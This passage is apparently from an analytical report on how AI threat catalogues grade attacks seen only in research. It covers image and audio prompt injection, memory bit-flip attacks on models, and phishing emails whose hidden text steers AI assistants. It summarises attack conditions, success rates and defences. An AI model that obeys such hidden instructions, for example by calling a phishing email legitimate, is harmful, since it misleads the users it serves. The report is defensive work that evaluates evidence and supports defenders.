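| Memory bit flips | Feasible, arguably demonstrated | CoarseHammer on a server with ordinary memory |
| Physical and sensor inputs | Demonstrated | Printed umbrellas that made commercial drones crash |
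| Energy attacks | Feasible | A calculated 58% rise in the energy a speech model uses |

Two of these grades depend on how one reads the definitions. CoarseHammer ran on real hardware, but the researchers chose the server, so readers could disagree about whether it counts as "a realistic system". The malicious files on Hugging Face came from real attackers but were ordinary malware.

### Why the gaps are where they are

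The first table has few empty cells, which makes the coverage look better than it is. Images and sound have entries almost everywhere because the catalogues sensibly sort attacks by what the attacker achieves, and a model that follows an attacker's instruction counts as hijacked whether the instruction was typed, drawn or spoken. ATLAS even covers instructions hidden in an image's pixels, under prompt obfuscation.

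When a catalogue has one prompt injection entry for text, images and audio, a team has to work out which of the listed mitigations apply to each. A company that filters text for suspicious instructions could mark prompt injection as addressed, even though its filter would miss an attack carried by a series of images or a perturbed recording.

The catalogues have a similar problem with energy attacks. The entries in ATLAS and OWASP fit a company that pays for servers and gets a large bill or a slow service. Draining a sensor's coin cell in five weeks is technically the same kind of attack, but the sensor's owner probably wouldn't think to look under Cost Harvesting.

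ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy cover physical attacks on classifiers better than the recent focus on agents would suggest, probably because these attacks are older. When MITRE started ATLAS in 2020, most research was about fooling classifiers, and attacks using stickers on road signs were already well known. ATLAS still describes edge devices such as sensor platforms as possible targets under Initial Access. ATT&CK has nothing comparable, which fits its requirement for real observations, since there seems to be no published case of a criminal using such an attack.

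Bit flips are the clearest gap in the catalogues. CWE describes how a program can disturb memory it has no right to change, but doesn't mention AI models. The AI catalogues have entries for altered models, but these are mostly written for cases where someone changed the training data or the model file, and a bit flip changes neither. The closest ATLAS entry, Manipulate AI Model, could be read broadly enough to include bit flips, but a reader wouldn't learn about the attack from it.

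Most companies could ignore the attack this year with little risk, because it requires very specific conditions. A cloud provider that rents out shared workstation cards is more exposed and would benefit from a catalogue entry.

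## How should a catalogue track an attack seen only in research?

The maintainers of a threat catalogue have to decide whether to list an attack before any criminal has used it. Waiting ensures that every entry describes a real danger. Adding attacks from research papers gives readers earlier warning, but they may have to pick it out from dozens of attacks that nobody will ever use. MITRE takes both approaches, limiting its ATT&CK catalogue to attacks seen in real use while accepting research in ATLAS and grading the evidence.

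### Waiting for a real attack

The best argument for waiting is that security teams have little time. Suppose, for illustration, that a catalogue lists 100 research attacks and criminals will eventually use five of them. A team that tests 20 at random will, on average, cover only one of those five. Attackers also target only a small share of the known flaws in ordinary software. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, looked at 139,473 published software flaws in October 2023. Over 30 days, attackers tried to exploit 3,852 of them, or 2.8%.

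Bit flips are a good test case. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021) argued that real bit-flip attacks were "far behind" laboratory demonstrations, because many memory chips couldn't be hammered, others had built-in defences, and the attacker had to know the model's architecture and parameters. The paper may understate the threat, since it was promoting a rival attack. Still, a company that has ignored bit flips since *DeepHammer* (2020) has probably lost nothing so far.

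But some of those reasons are now out of date. CoarseHammer doesn't need the parameter values, and it worked on memory with a built-in defence. A catalogue that lists only observed attacks has nowhere to record this change.

Waiting also works only if someone would notice the first real attack. The GitHub search that found 47 hidden-text attacks would have missed one inside a picture. Some defences also take years to introduce. A carmaker that left the infrared filter off its cameras can't add one with a software update.

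MITRE lists research attacks in ATLAS and lets readers filter them by grade. This seems the better policy for phones, cars and memory chips, as long as readers can trust the evidence behind each grade.

Promptfoo, a maker of AI testing tools, runs a catalogue that is unusually open about its evidence. Its entry *Hidden Image Jailbreak* says that the findings come from the cited paper and that Promptfoo doesn't claim anyone has reproduced them. Another entry, *Invisible Visual Prompt Injection*, leaves the severity unrated and notes that the paper doesn't identify which tiers of Claude and Gemini it attacked. The catalogue still contains mistakes, such as another copy of the hidden-image entry that refers readers to a different paper for its examples.

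### One study, many reports

It is a mistake to take an attack more seriously just because many sources report it. AudioHijack, which hides a computed change in a recording's echo, shows why. *Hidden audio attacks compromise AI voice systems*, a page on the news aggregator PulseAugur, groups four items about the attack, led by a report in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. ChannelNews' *Hidden Audio Attacks Could Turn AI Assistants Into Security Risks* presents it as a threat to smart speakers. Futurism's *The Quiet Place* describes the altered sound as "completely undetectable to the human ear" and imagines a victim playing it in the background as part of a song or film.

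Chen and colleagues, who developed the attack, didn't test a smart speaker, play the sound in a room or ask anyone to listen to it. All of this coverage comes from one set of experiments, so the additional articles add no new evidence.

Two success rates for instructions hidden in images, 24% and 31.8%, have also become separated from their source, Pathade (2025), *Invisible Injections*. Pathade used steganography, which hides data inside an ordinary-looking file, to put prompts in photographs in three ways: changing the lowest bits of pixel values, changing the frequency components that JPEG compression works with, and training a neural network to do the hiding.

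| Success rate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 24.3% | All eight models and all types of prompt |
| 31.8% | The neural network method alone |
| 14.8% to 18.3% | The three commercial models: GPT-4V, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro Vision |
| 28.4% to 36.8% | Four open models: LLaVA-1.5-13B, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 |

The 24% rate in TianPan.co's blog post *Prompt Injection in Multimodal Inputs* came from a laboratory test, although the post describes it as the rate "across production models" and adds, "That number isn't a lab artifact." The average for the three commercial models was 16.4%.

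SnailSploit's *Advanced Attack Tactics*, an attack catalogue, gives 31.8% as the rate for GPT-4V, Claude and LLaVA, although only the best of the three methods reached it. It also lists a 100% success rate for real-world audio against Qwen2-Audio. That figure probably comes from Sadasivan and colleagues, who did ten runs with one arrangement of speaker and phone. The catalogue gives image-based prompt injection a risk score of 240, which looks far more precise than evidence like this allows.

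The original numbers are also questionable. Pathade's definition of success included "subtle influence detectable through careful analysis". The paper presents 24.3% as the result of combining the three methods, yet this is lower than the best method's rate and almost the same as the three methods' average of 24.5%. Pathade also concludes that people couldn't spot the altered pictures better than chance, but they were right 54.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.4% to 57.0%, which excludes the 50% expected by chance. I would not be surprised if a second team got quite different results.

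 A catalogue shouldn't rely on these figures until someone has repeated the study.

An attack's reported success rate can more than double depending on how success is defined. In *VisInject* (2026), 50 of 6,615 pairs of responses (0.8%) showed some trace of the attacker's phrase, but only 19 (0.3%) contained a confirmed or partial injection.

Summaries of summaries also make it harder to count the evidence for an attack. Intelligibberish's *Images That Hijack AI* (2026) retells a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and TianPan.co cites the same note, so the three are not separate evidence.

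Companies that sell defences also have a reason to make an attack look new. IT-Online reported that DeepKeep had discovered "a new class" of vulnerability, InkJect, but Nagaraja and colleagues had already studied near-invisible instructions in photographs. A catalogue that gave every branded attack its own entry would add entries for techniques it already covered.

Security vendors also contribute to ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter thank CrowdStrike, Fortinet and AttackIQ, among other organizations. Catalogues should keep accepting vendors' contributions, because vendors see more real attacks than most people, but each entry should name whoever reported the attack and mention what they sell.

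### An incident without a victim

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. Its page on AudioHijack is titled *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants*. An AI wrote the page's summary and the explanation of its label, and a notice warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as the OECD's official views.

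| | The monitor's entry | What Chen and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Voice models in smart speakers and phones | Models on their own computers and three paid online services |
| Sound | "Inaudible" signals | Ordinary recordings with changes disguised as echo |
| Harm | "Direct harm", including privacy breaches | None: they used no personal data and sent everything to placeholder addresses |
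| Label | Incident | A demonstration of possible harm |

The monitor's separate "hazard" label, for events that could plausibly lead to harm, would fit AudioHijack much better. The explanation describes the harm as "realized or highly plausible", which blurs the distinction between the labels. A catalogue that relied on the monitor might therefore wrongly upgrade AudioHijack to "realized". A human editor could prevent this by asking who the victim was.

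### What software security can teach

Ordinary software has better systems for deciding which flaws are urgent. In November 2021, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, started a list of known exploited vulnerabilities. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and a clear remedy, such as an update. CISA also ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set deadlines. In 2023, it reported that agencies fixed them nine days faster on average than other flaws, though the deadlines may explain much of the difference.

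CISA's list covers past attacks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST publishes, estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its statistical model learns from recorded attacks and from facts about each flaw, such as whether attack code is public. FIRST used its October 2023 data to compare two ways of choosing what to fix:

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws covered |
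|---|---|---|
| Severity of at least 7 out of 10 | 57.4% | 82.2% |
| EPSS forecast of at least 10% | 2.7% | 63.2% |

The EPSS rule missed more than a third of the exploited flaws, but it required about one-twentieth of the work.

Nobody could build a similar forecast for image or audio injection today. EPSS matches recorded attacks to CVE identifiers, which most weaknesses in models don't have. Network sensors can often recognize a software exploit by its pattern, but a perturbation can look different in every picture. Above all, a forecasting model needs examples of successful attacks to learn from, and there are no known criminal cases of either attack. Experts can still estimate the risk, but a catalogue should label their estimates as guesses.

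CISA's approach is easier to copy. A catalogue could keep a short list of model attacks that have solid evidence of real use and a clear remedy. AI companies could help by saving the original picture or recording, not just a transcript, whenever an agent takes a suspicious action.

### From a name to a phishing email

Text prompt injection is one attack whose path from research to crime we can follow.

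| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | The programmer Simon Willison names prompt injection. Within days, Twitter users make a bot for remote jobs post absurd replies |
| February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection |
| July 2025 | The newspaper *Nikkei* reports hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 research papers |
| August 2025 | A malware analyst describes a phishing email with hidden text apparently meant to distract AI security tools |
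| August 2025 to September 2026 | The period in which Nakibly and Babo find 47 hidden-text attacks on GitHub |
| October 2026 | The email security company Barracuda describes a phishing campaign aimed at people and their AI assistants |

According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the email in the October campaign carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader. If the reader ignored it, hidden text could make an AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

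The delay between research and use was a few days if one counts pranks, almost three years if one counts cheating by academics, and about four years if one counts only this campaign. ATT&CK added prompt injection in October 2026, 15 months after the *Nikkei* report and more than four years after the attack was named.

This history is a poor guide to how soon criminals will use other attacks. It is a single case, and it stands out because the attack caught on. Hiding text in an email also takes no special skill, whereas AudioHijack requires a model's weights and some computing time, and hiding a pedestrian from a lidar requires lasers that can follow a moving car.

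### What should an entry contain?

A grade such as "demonstrated" leaves out most of what a defender needs to know. Cisco found that text in an image succeeded against GPT-4o 7.7% of the time at a readable size, compared with 35.6% for typed text. Rotating the image by 30 degrees roughly halved the success rate on Claude but made little difference to GPT-4o. An entry therefore has to record the conditions of each test. Here is how a fuller entry might look for AudioHijack and for CoarseHammer, the attack that flips bits in a model's high-precision numbers:

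| Field | AudioHijack | CoarseHammer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | Demonstrated | Feasible, arguably demonstrated |
| Conditions required | The weights of the target or a close relative; a way to alter a recording the user gives the model; for data theft, suitable tools | A program on the same machine as the model; knowledge of its architecture; high-precision numbers in memory that can be hammered |
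| System and version tested | 13 open models; Phi-4-Multimodal from Microsoft; the "latest" Voxtral Mini and Small from Mistral | Ten models on an Intel Kaby Lake server with Linux 7.0 and Samsung DDR4 memory |
| Real or simulated | Real online services, but with digital files and test tools | A real server; simulations for memory with very few weak cells |
| Not tested | Phones, smart speakers, sound played in a room, human listeners | Phones, graphics cards, newer DDR5 memory |
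| Independent replications | None found; the code is public | None found |
| Cost | 32 to 107 minutes on two graphics cards in one test | 24 to 32 seconds, after preparation |
| Defences tested | Warnings, self-checks and sound distortion did little; an attention detector caught 93% of attacks, or 69% once the attacker adapted | The memory's refresh defence and random placement of data didn't stop it; nor did Ranger or Aegis in simulation |
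| Defences not tested | Strict limits on tools, compulsory confirmation | Error correction, physical separation of programs' memory |
| Next review | June 2027, or when either company replaces its model | June 2027, or when someone tests newer memory |
| Would raise the grade | A confirmed attack on a real user | Success on a commercial cloud service or phone; a confirmed criminal attack |
| Would lower the grade | Other teams can't reproduce the results on the same models | Other teams can't reproduce the results on similar hardware |

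An entry needs the test date as well as the model version, because Mistral can move the "latest" label to a new model. Without the date, a team that repeats the attack next year may unknowingly test a different model.

The catalogue should record a fix separately from the grade, and lower the grade only if the original evidence turns out to be wrong. If Mistral made its models immune, Chen and colleagues would still have demonstrated the attack, and other products might remain exposed.

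Similar attacks don't count as replications either. *DeepHammer* came from a different team, but its attack had to flip particular bits, so it can't confirm CoarseHammer's claim that flipping almost any bit in the right block works.

Filling in all these fields for the roughly 170 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS would be a lot of work. An AI could write the first drafts, but the OECD's page shows why a person should check them. Maintainers could start with attacks whose defences take longest to introduce.

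### When can you multiply the conditions?

A list of conditions makes it tempting to calculate the overall risk. Suppose a company wants to know how likely it is that AudioHijack will harm it in the next year. With invented numbers, the calculation might be:

- There is a 20% chance that the company uses a model with public weights.
- If it does, there is a 50% chance that someone gives the model an altered recording.
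- If both happen, there is a 30% chance that the model does something harmful.

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%

Multiplying is correct here because each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Chen and colleagues multiplied measured rates in the same way when they tried to steal calendar data through Voxtral Mini. The model called the tools in 63% of trials, 97% of those calls had the right format, and 96% of the correctly formatted calls did what the attacker wanted, which gives a product of 59%.

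The calculation goes wrong if the 30% is an average over all companies. Companies that run open models might also be the ones that let their assistants act without confirmation. If the figure for those companies is 90%, the risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 9%, three times as high.

Attackers also choose their targets. If a criminal targets only companies with open models, the first probability becomes 100%, and the risk to each company is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. The 3% figure also covers only one route, and the same criminal could try hidden text in an email.

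Splitting a plan into many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Multiplying ten steps with an 80% chance each gives only 11%, even if several are the same step described twice.

Abumandour and colleagues assumed that weak memory cells occur independently when they calculated CoarseHammer's chance of causing at least one useful bit flip. If weak cells cluster, more blocks of memory will contain none, and the chance will be lower than calculated. Their test on a real server is better evidence because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

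Pathade combined four defences that stopped 23.7%, 18.9%, 32.1% and 28.4% of attacks when used alone. If they worked independently, they would stop 70% together. Pathade multiplies the share of attacks that get past all four by 0.85, which raises the share stopped to about 74%, close to the 73.4% in the paper. This adjustment assumes that the defences work better together than independent ones would. If they tend to catch the same attacks, the true figure is below 70%.

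A catalogue should therefore describe the conditions in words and give a combined probability only when someone has measured each step's success rate on cases that passed the earlier steps.

### Could a detailed entry help attackers?

A catalogue entry for an attack seen only in research could help attackers. A list of untested defences helps defenders decide what to try next, but it also shows attackers where a product may be weak. Listing each attack's costs and conditions would help a criminal choose the easiest one.

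When an attack has a public paper, though, a catalogue entry gives attackers little extra help. Chen and colleagues have already released AudioHijack's code and data, so an entry that leaves out code, payloads and settings reveals much less than the researchers did. The main danger is that the entry could lead a criminal to a paper they would never otherwise have found.

The usual compromise for software flaws is to delay publishing the details, often by about 90 days, so that the developer can release a fix first. This works less well for models, because a developer may have no complete fix and can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

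A catalogue could publish the conditions, test results and defences straight away, and share anything more sensitive only with the companies affected. It should be more cautious when a company reports an attack privately, because the entry would be the first public description of it. Delaying publication gives defenders time to prepare before criminals learn about the attack.
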